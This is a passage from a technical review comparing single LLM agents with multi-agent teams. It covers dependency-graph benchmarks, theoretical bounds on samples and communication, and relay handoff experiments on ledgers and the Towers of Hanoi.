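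It also does not show that every team would lose in this setting. The orchestrator planned without seeing the definitions of the database tools, and when it ordered a change to the data, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. Conversations in which the team ran out of tokens accounted for 74% of the average loss. Serving a customer is also largely sequential, because each reply depends on what the customer has just said or done. Task structure would therefore predict a loss at every baseline, which is closer to what happened.

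Results from stronger models are mixed. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on Vibe Code Bench, a programming benchmark, using GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium and maximum reasoning effort. The teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as single agents. The difference in score was statistically significant only for GPT 6 Sol at medium effort. The article suggests more reasoning effort as an alternative to a team.

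*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis et al., 2026) found large gains where baselines are very low. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, teams of agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 shared their discoveries through a common folder. Each team solved as many tasks as four times as many agents working independently, although even the largest team solved only about 8%. The agents had no assigned roles, so their advantage came from sharing discoveries during the search rather than from dividing a task in advance.

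But a low baseline did not guarantee that a team would help. Park and colleagues found that independent agents could do better than a team when compute was limited or when agents had no clear measure of progress. A team could also help when the baseline was already high. On a problem of packing shapes together, four independent Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached a best score of 0.893, close to the previous record of 0.894, and a team of four reached 0.922. The 45% threshold does not clearly apply to this score, which measures the quality of a solution rather than the share of tasks solved.

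### Predicting the winner before starting

A useful rule has to help someone choose an arrangement before trying the alternatives. Kim and colleagues report that their equation picks the best of the five arrangements for 87% of held-back configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a model that uses only capability. The equation had been fitted to other configurations from the same benchmarks. When they left out a whole benchmark, the equation predicted its absolute scores poorly.

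The equation also predicted the wrong best team structure for all three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. It predicted that a hybrid team would score highest, at 56%, but hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%, and a centralised or decentralised team beat them for every model. For GPT-5.2, the hybrid team scored six points lower than a single agent. The equation gave identical predictions for all three models although their single-agent scores differed by up to 11 points, so it was not using each model's own baseline. The simple 45% rule did better here, since teams gained clearly for the two models below the threshold and only slightly for the model at the threshold.

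Other systems choose between a single agent and a team for each task. EffGen, a framework for building agents, has a router that scores a task's complexity before running it. To validate such a score, researchers need to run both a single agent and a team on the same tasks and check that the team does better on the tasks the router would send to it. A score that predicts only which tasks are hard doesn't pass this test, because a task can be just as hard for a team as for a single agent.

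Yang and Shi's results suggest that a score based on the task alone would be a poor predictor of whether a team helps. Four of their models, from OpenAI and Google, attempted the same 150 tasks both alone and in a team. On 33 tasks, only one of the four models did better in a team. On five tasks two models did, and on no task did three or four. Each result comes from only three attempts, so some of these gains are probably chance. In this setting, a router would have had to take the model into account as well as the task.

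Gao and colleagues propose routing requests between a single agent and a team. One way is a cascade, which tries the cheaper option first and passes on only the failures. Suppose one agent solves 60% of requests at a cost of 1 per request, and a team costs 4. If the system can recognise every failure, the average cost is 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6, compared with 4 for sending everything to the team. A cascade doesn't require predicting how complex a request is, but it does require a reliable check on the answer. It therefore works well for code with good tests, and less well for a research report in which mistakes are as hard to find as the right answer.

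## What happens when structural features are varied one at a time

Finance-Agent and PlanCraft differ in more than structure, so a cleaner method is to build custom tasks and change one structural feature at a time. Three research groups did this in work published in 2026. They measured different things: how accurate teams are, how many training examples they need, and how many messages they have to send.

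### Five measures of a dependency graph

*MAS-Orchestra* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2026) introduced MASBench, a Salesforce benchmark in which every question comes with its dependency graph. Most of the material comes from iGSM, a program that generates school arithmetic problems with a chosen structure. The researchers take five measures from the graph and vary each in steps of two.

| Measure | What it counts | Values | Answers that count towards the score |
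|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Steps in the longest chain containing the answer | 2 to 12 | Final |
| Horizon | Intermediate answers that later steps reuse | 2 to 8 | Intermediate and final |
| Breadth | Most inputs to any one step | 2 to 8 | Final |
| Parallel | Independent groups of steps | 2 to 8 | Final, one per group |
| Robustness | Steps that carry a false note | 2 to 6 | Intermediate and final |

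In one question with a depth of 4, a grocer sells tins of olives and tins of fish. Each tin of olives contains 21 units of sorghum and no other ingredient. The number of tins of fish is 15 times the total units of ingredients in a tin of olives, and the number of tins of olives is three times the units of sorghum in one. To count the grocer's products, an agent has to find the sorghum in a tin of olives, then the tin's total ingredients, then the number of tins of fish, then the total number of products. The total is 378, but the expected answer is 10, because iGSM's numbers start again at 0 after 22.

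A horizon question is a series of problems in which later problems reuse earlier answers. In one example, the answer to the first problem is 14, the number of sloths in a forest. The answer to the third is 20 more than that number, which appears there only as "answer 1". A breadth question includes a step with several inputs, such as a number of camping backpacks that is the sum of two other counts. A parallel question is a series of problems that should be unrelated.

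As a robustness check, the researchers keep the depth at 4 and mix the arithmetic with a search for numbers hidden in filler text. A passage might give the "magic number" for "open-elephant" as 7953166, followed by a note with an instruction to verify the information and a different number, 5614226.

Two of the published examples fit their definitions poorly. One, with a breadth of 4, asks how many organs a hydra has. The answer follows from two statements: a park in Bangkok has no hydras, and a hydra has 21 times as many venae cavae as the park has hydras. An agent never has to combine four inputs to answer. The example is rated 4 because breadth measures the step with the most inputs anywhere in the graph, even if the answer doesn't depend on that step.

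The parallel example has four problems and a note that each is independent, but a worker that received only the fourth could not solve it. The only information in that problem is that Washington has as many kelp forest tanks as Chicago has enclosures. The expected answer, 18, matches the sum of Chicago's three kinds of enclosure after subtracting 23 (7 + 17 + 17 − 23 = 18), and those figures come from the first two problems. If many questions are like this, the parallel scores understate what a team could gain from truly independent work.

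### How each feature affected accuracy

Ke and colleagues trained an orchestrator by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and learns from those that score well. The orchestrator designs a whole team in one step, choosing how many workers to use, what to ask each one and which workers pass results to which others. The workers reason step by step without tools. The single agent used for comparison is one such worker, given the whole question and no extra training.

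With the small model Qwen-2.5-7B as both orchestrator and worker, the team beat the single agent on most structures but not on depth. Ke and colleagues attribute the exception to the overhead of coordinating agents on a strict chain of steps. Kim and colleagues explained the losses on PlanCraft the same way.

When the much larger GPT-OSS-120B was the worker, the team's advantage shrank on depth, horizon, breadth and parallel questions, leaving no net improvement. The questions had not changed, so their structure cannot explain the difference. This supports the view that a team helps less when one agent already does well, and Ke and colleagues conclude that teams work best "at the edge of sub-agent competence". However, the orchestrator was still the 7B model, so some of the lost advantage may come from a weak model instructing a much stronger one.

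The orchestrator learned to arrange its workers to suit the structure of the task. For parallel questions, it usually ran as many workers side by side as there were problems. For depth and breadth questions, it mostly used workers in sequence to parse the question, solve it, check the result and write the answer. But a suitable arrangement was not enough to beat a strong single agent.

The gap was largest on robustness. The single agent tended to accept the false notes and scored close to zero, even with GPT-OSS-120B, while the team did far better. But the team's orchestrator had been trained on questions with false notes, and the single agent had not. When the researchers trained the orchestrator only on the other kinds of question, the team also scored close to zero. The team's advantage therefore depended on this training, and a single agent with the same training might also have improved.

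Ke and colleagues also varied the orchestrator, though this tested the kind of model more than its size. GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did worse than the smaller Qwen model, which is tuned to follow instructions. GPT-OSS-20B tended to solve the problem itself and then pass it to one worker. A 7B reasoning model also did worse than Qwen, so size was not the cause. The results don't show whether a larger instruction-following model would be a better orchestrator.

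More reasoning by the workers did not help either side under the default limit of 512 tokens, because the longer reasoning ran into the limit. When the researchers raised the limit to 120,000 tokens, the team still had its greatest advantage in robustness.

Grading, which Ke and colleagues call the verification protocol, might matter separately from structure. When intermediate answers count, an agent can't score by reaching the right final answer through a wrong step. Intermediate answers can also be part of the training reward, which gives the orchestrator more to learn from. With the small workers, the team of agents gained on horizon questions, where intermediate answers count, but not on depth questions, where only the last answer does. But horizon questions also come divided into numbered problems, which makes them easier to share out. The experiment can't separate these explanations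 because each measure uses only one kind of grading. Grading the same depth questions both ways would separate them.

The comparison also doesn't match compute, so extra model calls may explain some of the team's gains.

### Breadth, width and parallel width

Three small tasks show that MASBench's breadth, the width in Tang and colleagues' paper, and parallel width are different quantities, although breadth is easy to confuse with the other two.

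| Task | Breadth in MASBench (most inputs to one step) | Width in Tang and colleagues (capabilities per step) | Parallel width (steps that can run at once) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four unrelated sums | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| A four-chapter story in which each chapter draws on all the earlier ones | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| One paragraph that needs law, chemistry and Japanese | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Parallel width could favour a team because each agent can start its branch with a fresh context. In Anchan and Sen's model, a single agent that works through *W* independent branches of *L* steps each accumulates a context proportional to *WL*, and its extra error grows with the square of that amount. If each branch gets a fresh context, the extra error grows only in proportion to *W*. A single agent that clears its context between branches would get the same benefit, so Anchan and Sen call the effect of parallel width "a statement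 about context management".

Greater width in Tang and colleagues' sense makes each step harder, so a second attempt is more useful. High breadth in MASBench means that one step must combine many results. A team may gather those results faster, but some agent still has to combine them.

Benchmarks for research agents give width and depth further meanings. In *DR-Arena* (2026), width is the number of related facts an answer must combine, which is close to MASBench's breadth. In *DeepWideSearch* (2025), width is how much information an agent must collect, and depth refers to reasoning over several steps. Two papers can therefore both report that "wide" tasks favour teams when they have tested different things.

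### How many examples a team needs to learn

Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, ask whether a team can learn a task from fewer examples than a single agent. In their model, *K* agents take turns writing one segment each of an answer, and each agent can see the earlier segments. The reward is the average of the segments' scores. The subtasks are independent if each segment's score depends only on that segment, and dependent if it also depends on earlier segments.

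Three theorems give a number of examples that is enough to come within *ε* of the best possible average reward with probability at least 1 − *δ*. Up to constant factors, these numbers are:

- for a single agent, [*d* log(*LB*/*ε*) + log(1/*δ*)] / *ε*²
- for a team with independent subtasks, [*d*ₘₐₓ log(*γ*/*ε*) + log(1/*δ*)] / *ε*²
- for a team with dependent subtasks, *K*²[Σ *dᵢ* log(*LᵢBᵢ*/*ε*) + log(*K*/*δ*)] / *ε*²

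Here *d* is the effective number of trainable parameters, *L* is an upper limit on how strongly the output responds to a change in them, and *B* is an upper limit on how far they can range. A subscript *i* marks the values for agent *i*, *d*ₘₐₓ is the largest *dᵢ*, and *γ* is the largest product *LᵢBᵢ*.

The main difference is that independent subtasks together need only as many examples as the hardest one, because all the agents can learn from the same examples at once, while the requirements of dependent subtasks add up. That sum is also multiplied by *K*², a factor Su and Wu attribute to early agents' errors spreading to later ones.

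Suppose four agents each have a quarter of the single agent's parameters. Ignoring logarithms, their bound is a quarter of the single agent's for independent subtasks and 16 times the single agent's for dependent ones. To keep an advantage on dependent subtasks, the four agents together would have to have fewer than about a sixteenth of the single agent's parameters.

These bounds give a sufficient number of examples, not the minimum, so a higher bound doesn't prove that a team learns more slowly. The bound for dependent subtasks is particularly loose because it ignores how strong the dependence is. Independent subtasks are a special case in which the earlier segments don't matter, so a four-agent task with independent subtasks satisfies both the bound of a quarter and the bound of 16 times.

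#### When the parts only roughly fit the whole

Many tasks have subtasks that partly depend on each other. Su and Wu therefore consider a team that trains as if the subtasks were independent when they are not. Their alignment factor, *α*, is the largest possible gap between the true reward for the whole answer and the average of separate scores for its parts. Despite the name, a large *α* means poor alignment. A report whose chapters are good individually but contradict each other would have a large *α*.

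The misfit replaces *ε* with *ε* − 2*α* in the bound for independent subtasks. If the target is to come within 0.10 of the best reward, an *α* of 0.02 reduces the margin to 0.06 and multiplies the number of examples by about 2.8. The bound for four equal agents is then still about 30% below the single agent's, but at an *α* of 0.03 it is 56% above. At 0.05 or more, the theorem gives no guarantee however many examples the team has. To estimate *α*, Su and Wu suggest scoring a sample of answers both ways and taking a high percentile of the gaps.

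#### The tests

The first tests use an artificial task in which very small neural networks predict a series of numbers. Each number depends on its own inputs, random noise and *λ* times the average of the earlier numbers. Setting *λ* to 0 makes the subtasks independent, and raising it towards 1 makes them more dependent. Of all the tests in the three studies, these come closest to changing only dependence.

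The team needed fewer examples than the single agent when the subtasks were independent, and more when they were dependent. Su and Wu varied the number of agents from one to four while keeping total capacity fixed, and this contrast grew with each added agent. With weak dependence (*λ* = 0.1), the team and the single agent did about equally well, and with *λ* = 1 the team fell behind. Dependence reduced the team's advantage gradually, which the theorem for dependent subtasks can't represent.

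They then trained the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. In the independent version, they joined two unrelated problems and gave one to each agent. In the dependent version, one agent wrote the reasoning for a single problem and the other wrote the answer. The team again learned more efficiently than the single agent in the independent version, but less efficiently in the dependent version.

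This test is less controlled than the artificial one, because solving two problems differs from solving one in two stages in length and in the kind of work each agent does, as well as in dependence. The second agent in the pipeline also has little to do if the reasoning it receives is right, and is unlikely to reach the correct answer if that reasoning is wrong. A fairer dependent version would join two problems of the same length and make the second use the first one's answer, as MASBench's horizon questions do.

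### What messages make possible

In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) prove how much communication a team needs when no agent sees the whole input. They divide an input of length *N* equally among *w* agents that run on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They use "width" in another sense, to mean the number of agents, *w*. Depth is the longest chain of steps in the team's run, including messages, and represents the time taken. Size is the total number of steps taken by all the agents.

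On any task, one agent can imitate a team by playing each agent in turn, with the same total work up to a constant factor (Proposition 4.1). A team can therefore save time but not total work. If a task needs only a fixed number of messages, however long the input and however many agents share it, one agent can solve it in a fixed number of steps (Proposition 4.2), so the time a team saves can grow only if the number of messages grows too.

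The table gives the bounds for three kinds of task. *O*(*x*) means that with some method, the bounded quantity grows no faster than *x*, and Θ(*x*) means that with the best possible method, it grows in proportion to *x*. A message broadcast to all the agents counts as one message.

| Task | Total work | Time | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Θ(*w*) | Θ(1) | Θ(1) |
| State tracking | Θ(*N*) | *O*(*N*/*w* + log *w*) | Θ(*w*) |
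| *k*-hop reasoning | *O*(*wk*) | *O*(*k*) | Θ(*k*) |

Recall means finding one item in a list, such as the phone number that belongs to a name. Each agent searches its own part of the list, and the one that finds the number reports it. The time and the number of messages stay constant as the list grows. The team is no faster than one agent, because a transformer can look up an item in a single step. But the team can handle a list too long for one agent's context.

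State tracking means following a series of changes to find the final state, such as the position after a sequence of chess moves. The simplest case is parity, which asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A single agent has to go through all *N* digits. In a team, each agent finds the parity of its own block of digits, and the agents then combine their results in pairs, round by round, as in the shortcut for the ledger's final total.

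Ignoring constant factors, one agent takes 1,024 steps to process 1,024 digits. With 32 agents, each processes 32 digits, and combining their results takes five more rounds, for a total of 37 steps and about 32 messages. With 1,024 agents, the time falls to 11 steps, but the number of messages rises to about 1,024. No team can do much better, because *w* agents need time at least proportional to *N*/*w* to process *N* digits, and every agent has to send something when every block can change the answer.

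A *k*-hop question has *k* links, so "Who is the boss of George's friend?" is a two-hop question. A manager asks all the agents who George's friend is, the agent that holds the fact replies, and the manager then asks who that friend's boss is. With 500 facts split among 25 agents, a ten-hop question takes ten rounds and up to 250 searches. One agent that could read all the facts would need only ten searches. In the worst case, where the facts alternate between two agents, adding more agents does not reduce the time, except possibly by a logarithmic factor.

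#### Whether real models behave as predicted

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested these methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, with fixed rules for who sent what to whom. Their baseline was a majority vote among eight agents that each read the whole input, so the results don't measure whether a team does better than one agent.

To test recall, the researchers hid a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco in documents of 10,000 to 100,000 words. Averaged over all lengths and positions, the 8B model found the sentence 94% of the time by voting and 99.6% of the time when each worker read 2,000 words of the document. In the longest documents, the rates were 73% and 100%. On short lists of paired items, however, voting was sometimes better.

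On the parity task, combining results in stages worked better than voting, and the gap widened as strings grew from 16 to 512 digits. As predicted, the longest chain of tokens mostly shrank as the number of messages rose. It grew slightly at the highest message counts because agents used tokens to repeat the question and explain their method.

The *k*-hop tests used 4 to 20 hops and 100 to 500 facts. The question-by-question method generally beat voting, especially with more facts and hops. At four hops, voting sometimes won, perhaps because each extra round can introduce an error.

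The time bounds leave out such errors, but an appendix estimates their effect on parity. If agents combine results in groups of *g* and each call is wrong with probability *ε*, independently of the others, the final answer is wrong with probability

[1 − (1 − 2*ε*)^*M*] / 2, where *M* = (*N* − 1)/(*g* − 1) is the number of calls.

Splitting 256 digits into groups of four takes *M* = 85 calls. If 0.1% of calls go wrong, the final answer is wrong 8% of the time. If 1% go wrong, it is wrong 41% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Groups of 16 need 17 calls, which would cut that 41% to 15% if the error rate per call stayed the same. A team designed for speed can therefore lose accuracy by dividing the work too finely.

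Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove that voting can't replace this division of labour when time is short. If each agent reasons for only about log *N* steps, computing parity by vote requires a number of agents that grows exponentially with a power of *N*, whereas combining results in stages requires only *N* agents in the same time.

### What counts as dependence

All three studies find that teams gain less when subtasks depend on one another's results. In MASBench, depth was the one structure where small workers gained nothing from working in a team. In Su and Wu's tests, dependence between subtasks removed the team's advantage in learning, and in *k*-hop reasoning it prevents a team from saving time.

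Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, report a similar split with newer models, although they compare existing benchmarks rather than custom-built tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single agent solved 76.7% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, while three established team methods solved between 67% and 71%. On the everyday assistant tasks in AgentIF-OneDay, the single agent scored 53.6 and the same team methods scored 52.7, 59.9 and 65.9. Results with GPT-5.6 Luna were similar. The researchers infer that the steps in command-line tasks are more tightly connected, but the two benchmarks also differ in subject and grading.

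The studies disagree about what makes a task sequentially dependent. MASBench's measure gives the same depth to following 20 changes of state and answering a 20-hop question. A team can follow the changes of state faster than one agent, because partial results can be combined in any grouping. It can't speed up the 20-hop question, because each step depends on the answer to the previous one. A team could also speed up some of MASBench's arithmetic chains, because an agent can merge "multiply by 15" and "add 20" into one rule before it knows the starting number.

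Su and Wu's definition concerns how the parts of a task affect each other's marks. If no chapter of a report needed another's text, the chapters would be independent in MASBench's graph. Su and Wu would still count them as dependent if each chapter's mark depended on whether it agreed with the earlier ones.

The amount of information that passes between steps also matters. Yuan and colleagues propose starting a new agent only at bridge edges, which are arrows whose removal would split a dependency graph into separate pieces. Every arrow in the 13-entry ledger is a bridge, so an agent could stop at any entry and hand over a single number, even though the task is fully sequential.

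## When a long sequential task is better split among agents

If every step of a task needs the previous step's result, a team can't finish it sooner than one agent, but it might finish it more accurately. A single agent's context fills up as it works. If a fuller context leads to more mistakes, handing the task to an agent with a fresh context could improve accuracy, even though the new agent has to rely on the previous agent's notes. Anchan and Sen built a model of this trade-off that predicts how long a task must be for splitting it to be worthwhile.

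### Fuller contexts against lost information

The model compares a single agent with a relay, in which each agent does some consecutive steps and then writes a summary for the next agent. The task succeeds only if every step does, and steps fail independently. Each step's loss is the negative natural logarithm of its chance of success. Because the steps' chances of success multiply, their losses add. When failures are rare, the loss is close to the failure rate, so a 1% failure rate gives a loss of about 0.01.

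| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *L* | Number of steps in the task | varies |
| *c*₀ | Length of the task statement | 1,000 tokens |
| *k* | Text that each step adds to the context | 400 tokens |
| *s* | Length of a summary | 300 tokens |
| *λ* | Rise in a step's loss for each token in the context | 0.000005 |
| *h* | Loss from each handoff | 0.02 |

The handoff loss *h* covers only the harm from information that the summary omits or garbles. The benefit of a shorter context enters separately, through *λ*. The example is a ledger with one transaction per step, for which Anchan and Sen chose plausible values rather than measured ones. With these values, an agent with a fresh context gets about 1% of transactions wrong. A single agent gets 5% wrong by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th.

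Suppose first that each agent in the relay does one step. At step *t*, the single agent's context holds *c*₀ + *kt* tokens and the fresh agent's holds *c*₀ + *s* + *k*. The single agent's extra loss at that step is therefore *λ*[*k*(*t* − 1) − *s*]. Added up from the second step to the last, this comes to

*λkL*(*L* − 1)/2 − *λs*(*L* − 1).

The relay makes *L* − 1 handoffs, which cost (*L* − 1)*h*. Dividing both amounts by *L* − 1 shows that the relay does better when *λkL*/2 − *λs* is greater than *h*. The shortest task for which this holds, the crossover depth, has

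*L*∗ = ⌊2(*h* + *λs*)/(*λk*)⌋ + 1

steps, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. (If the formula gives 1, the crossover is 2, because a one-step task has no handoff.) For the ledger, 2(0.02 + 0.0015)/0.002 is 21.5, so *L*∗ is 22. One agent should do ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and a relay does better on longer ones.

### How many steps each agent should do

Handing over after every transaction is wasteful, because each handoff has a cost and the context has hardly grown. If each agent does *m* steps, its growing context adds an average loss of about *λkm*/2 per step, while the handoff adds *h*/*m* per step. On a long task, the total is lowest when these two amounts are equal, which gives

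*m*∗ = √(2*h*/(*λk*)).

For the ledger this is √20, or about 4.5, so each agent should do four or five transactions. By the model's formulas, a single agent gets a ledger of 100 transactions entirely right 0.002% of the time, compared with 4.8% for a relay with one transaction per agent and 16% for a relay with five per agent. Longer turns also let the relay beat a single agent on shorter ledgers. With five transactions per agent, it is already ahead on a ledger of eight.

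If accuracy does not depend on context length, *λ* is zero and a relay gains nothing from fresh contexts. A single agent then never does worse, however long the task. Tran and Kiela's theorem, which favours a single agent, assumes this.

A real model's accuracy may not fall linearly as its context grows. If accuracy holds steady up to some context length and then drops, handing off before that point only does harm, so each agent should do as many steps as fit below it. If accuracy falls and then levels off, a handoff can do more harm than good when the next agent takes only one step, but be worthwhile when it takes several. In one of Anchan and Sen's examples, a relay with one step per agent never beats the single agent, while a relay with two steps per agent always does at depths of 28 or more.

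Whether accuracy falls as the context grows can depend on what counts as a mistake. In a pilot, Anchan and Sen put up to about 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose before arithmetic problems and gave them to gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. It got the arithmetic wrong about 5% of the time at every length. But the context began with an instruction to put the answer on its own line, and the share of responses without that line rose from zero to 25.5% as the prose got longer. Of those 51 responses, 47 still had the right number. A developer could probably fix much of this by repeating the instruction next to the question, which would cost less to run than a second agent.

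### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen also tested the model on ledgers, again using gpt-oss-20b. An agent had to keep a running balance through deposits, withdrawals, fees, holds, and releases or reversals of earlier entries. A release or reversal gave only the identifier of a transaction between three and twelve steps back, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in the notes it received.

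The single agent worked through the whole ledger in one conversation. In the relay, each agent did five transactions and then wrote a note of up to about 300 tokens with the balance, all open holds and the last twelve transactions. Both had a limit of 512 tokens per transaction and attempted the same 100 ledgers at each depth.

To make predictions, the researchers needed to know how quickly accuracy falls as the context grows and how much each handoff loses. They took the first from the single agent's runs on these ledgers, in which its failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with less than 2,000 tokens in context to 71% with more than 36,000. To measure the handoff loss, they had an agent do 12 transactions on each of 100 separate ledgers, and then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. Agents starting from the note made fewer mistakes (2.0% against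 5.2%) because their contexts were shorter. After adjusting for context length, the researchers found a loss of about 0.036 per handoff. The formula for *m*∗ then gives 4.8 transactions per agent, close to the five that Anchan and Sen had chosen in advance.

These measurements put the crossover at a depth of 10. The table compares the predicted success rates with the results. The predictions leave out percentage fees, because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong. The last two columns count ledgers whose final balance was exactly right.

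| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Relay, predicted | Relay, observed | Final balance right, single agent | Final balance right, relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% | 0% | 10% |

The relay outperformed the single agent at all three depths, so splitting a task can help even when its steps are strictly sequential. Every prediction was within nine percentage points of the result, but only the relay's predictions are a real test, because the single agent's come from the same runs as its results.

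On the longest ledgers, the relay beat the single agent while generating about as many tokens. At 20 transactions it generated twice as many (1,611 against 806), mostly because of the notes. At 100 transactions both generated about 10,000, because the single agent reasoned at greater length as its context grew. The single agent also had to reread that context at every step, so it took in two million tokens per ledger, compared with 200,000 for the relay.

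The token limit may have hurt the single agent, which hit it on 5.1% of calls, compared with 0.13% for the relay. The relay still led when Anchan and Sen looked only at ledgers where neither hit the limit, though only 12 such ledgers remained at a depth of 100.

The experiment covers one small model with its reasoning set to low. It did not test the predicted crossover of about 10 transactions, because the shortest ledgers had 20. The uncertainty range for that prediction runs from 6 to 27 transactions, and the range for the handoff loss includes zero, so there may be no loss. Anchan and Sen chose how to analyse the data after all the runs were complete, so the close match between predictions and results is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance would be.

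The notes suited the task unusually well because each one listed the last twelve transactions, and no release or reversal referred back further than that. In most real projects, nobody knows in advance which details a later step will need.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a relay in which each agent made only one move. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each agent ran on the small model gpt-4.1-mini. It received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the position of every disk, and returned its move and the new position.

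Several agents attempted each move independently, until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If an agent is right with probability *p* and all wrong answers agree with each other, a lead of *v* votes picks the right answer with probability

1 / [1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*v*].

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues found for short responses, and that errors are independent. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves is practically zero. Requiring a two-vote lead raises it to about 35%, and requiring a three-vote lead raises it to 99.9%. In the experiment, the system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

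The agents' errors were partly correlated. One move needed 18 votes because many agents misread the list of disks on a peg and took the bottom disk for the top one. The researchers discarded any response that was too long or badly formatted, because such responses were more often wrong. This left fewer moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

Meyerson and colleagues also show that the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of steps per agent, because two votes agree only if all their steps match. But the growth is slow when errors are rare. At one error per 1,000 steps, their formula makes ten steps per agent only about 1% more expensive than one, and a thousand steps 2.7 times as expensive. The result therefore supports very short turns less strongly than exponential growth might suggest. A model that makes more errors as its context grows would need shorter turns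 than the formula implies.

Voting cannot recover information that is missing from a handoff, because every voter receives the same message. In Anchan and Sen's model, a relay of *L* agents that each do one step succeeds with probability at most *e*^(−(*L* − 1)*h*), where *h* is the loss per handoff, however reliable the votes are. For a 90% chance of success over a million handoffs, *h* can be no more than about one ten-millionth. The loss in the ledger experiment was more than 300,000 times as large. A summary that usually contains what matters is not reliable enough over that many handoffs, so each agent has to pass on the complete state.

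This is possible because the puzzle's state is explicit and compact. Three short lists give the position of every disk, and together with the previous move and the strategy they determine the next move, so very little has to pass between steps. In a long investigation, by contrast, a later step may depend on why an agent rejected an idea fifty steps earlier, and any short list might omit the reason.

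Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, so their run tests only whether agents can carry out a known plan. A short computer program could solve the same puzzle. In a smaller experiment, agents split up multiplication problems themselves and voted on each split. With enough votes, they solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The researchers leave open which important tasks can't be broken into steps this small.

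### When a long input can be divided

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, studied a related case in which the input is long from the start. Workers each read one chunk of a text, and a manager combines their answers. The workers don't wait for each other as they would in a relay, but both setups raise the question of what is lost when no agent sees everything.

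The researchers divide the error into three parts. Cross-chunk dependence covers information that even perfect answers about each chunk would miss. Model confusion comes from workers' mistakes, which become more common as each worker reads more text. Combining error comes from the manager's mistakes when the workers' answers are right. The system keeps a share of the ideal score equal to the product of three factors, one for each part. With factors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, for example, it would keep about 68%.

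The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-70B on inputs of 128,000 tokens. The scores use different scales, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Task | One agent reads everything | Chunks of 1,000 tokens | Best chunk size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a list | 0.15 | 0.99 | 1.00 (16,000 or 32,000) |
| Find, say, the second-smallest number | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.57 (16,000) |
| Answer questions about a text | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.63 (16,000) |
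| Summarise a book | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.28 (8,000) |
| Identify a character in a script | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.17 (64,000) |

Model confusion is the main source of error in the first two tasks, so splitting the input helps a great deal, even when the chunks are tiny. On the number task, Llama working on chunks of the list also beat GPT-4o, a stronger model that scored 0.33 when it read the whole list alone. Question answering and summarization work best with medium-sized chunks, because very small ones separate facts that belong together.

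In the last task, the agent reads a script with one character's name hidden and has to infer the name from how the characters talk to each other. The clues are spread throughout the script, and splitting it into chunks did not beat the single agent at any chunk size. The main problem is that the chunks depend on each other, so better workers would not help much.

The number task also shows how instructions can reduce the error from combining answers. The manager can reliably find the second-smallest number overall if each worker reports the two smallest numbers in its chunk, but not if each reports only the second-smallest. Xu and colleagues used a planning agent to work out such instructions.

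These models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle 128,000 tokens much better. That would shrink the gains in the first rows of the table, but it would not make the character task easier to divide.

### Why PlanCraft went the other way

In Kim and colleagues' study, teams did far worse than a single agent on PlanCraft, even though its crafting problems are sequential like the ledgers. One likely reason is that the problems are short. The single agent made the diorite wall in three turns, and it averaged 7.2 turns across the study. A context that short degrades little, so handoffs have drawbacks and almost no benefit. Coding tasks can be much longer. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that one coding model averaged 154 turns and eight million tokens per problem on a set of software repairs.

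Short chains explain why splitting PlanCraft could not help, but not why it hurt so much. The drop from the single agent's score to the best team's is about 0.5 in Anchan and Sen's units, roughly 14 times the loss from one ledger handoff. The inventory is also an explicit state that every agent could see, so passing it on should have caused little loss. Much of the drop probably came from how the teams divided the work. An agent in a ledger relay takes over the whole job for five transactions, while the PlanCraft teams split a three-turn job by role. Testing a relay on longer crafting problems would help separate the effect of chain length from that of dividing the work by role, since the model predicts that the relay would eventually beat the single agent.

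### One agent that clears its own context

One objection is that none of these gains requires a second agent. In the ledger experiment, the relay agents all ran on the same model and took turns. A single agent that wrote the same note every five transactions and then cleared its context would make the same model calls and get the same results. Anchan and Sen accept this and describe it as decomposition without a second agent.

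Developers already build agents this way. According to *Slipstream* (2026), the dominant approach for long tasks is now compaction, in which an agent replaces its history with a shorter version and carries on. Agents often compact well before their context is full.

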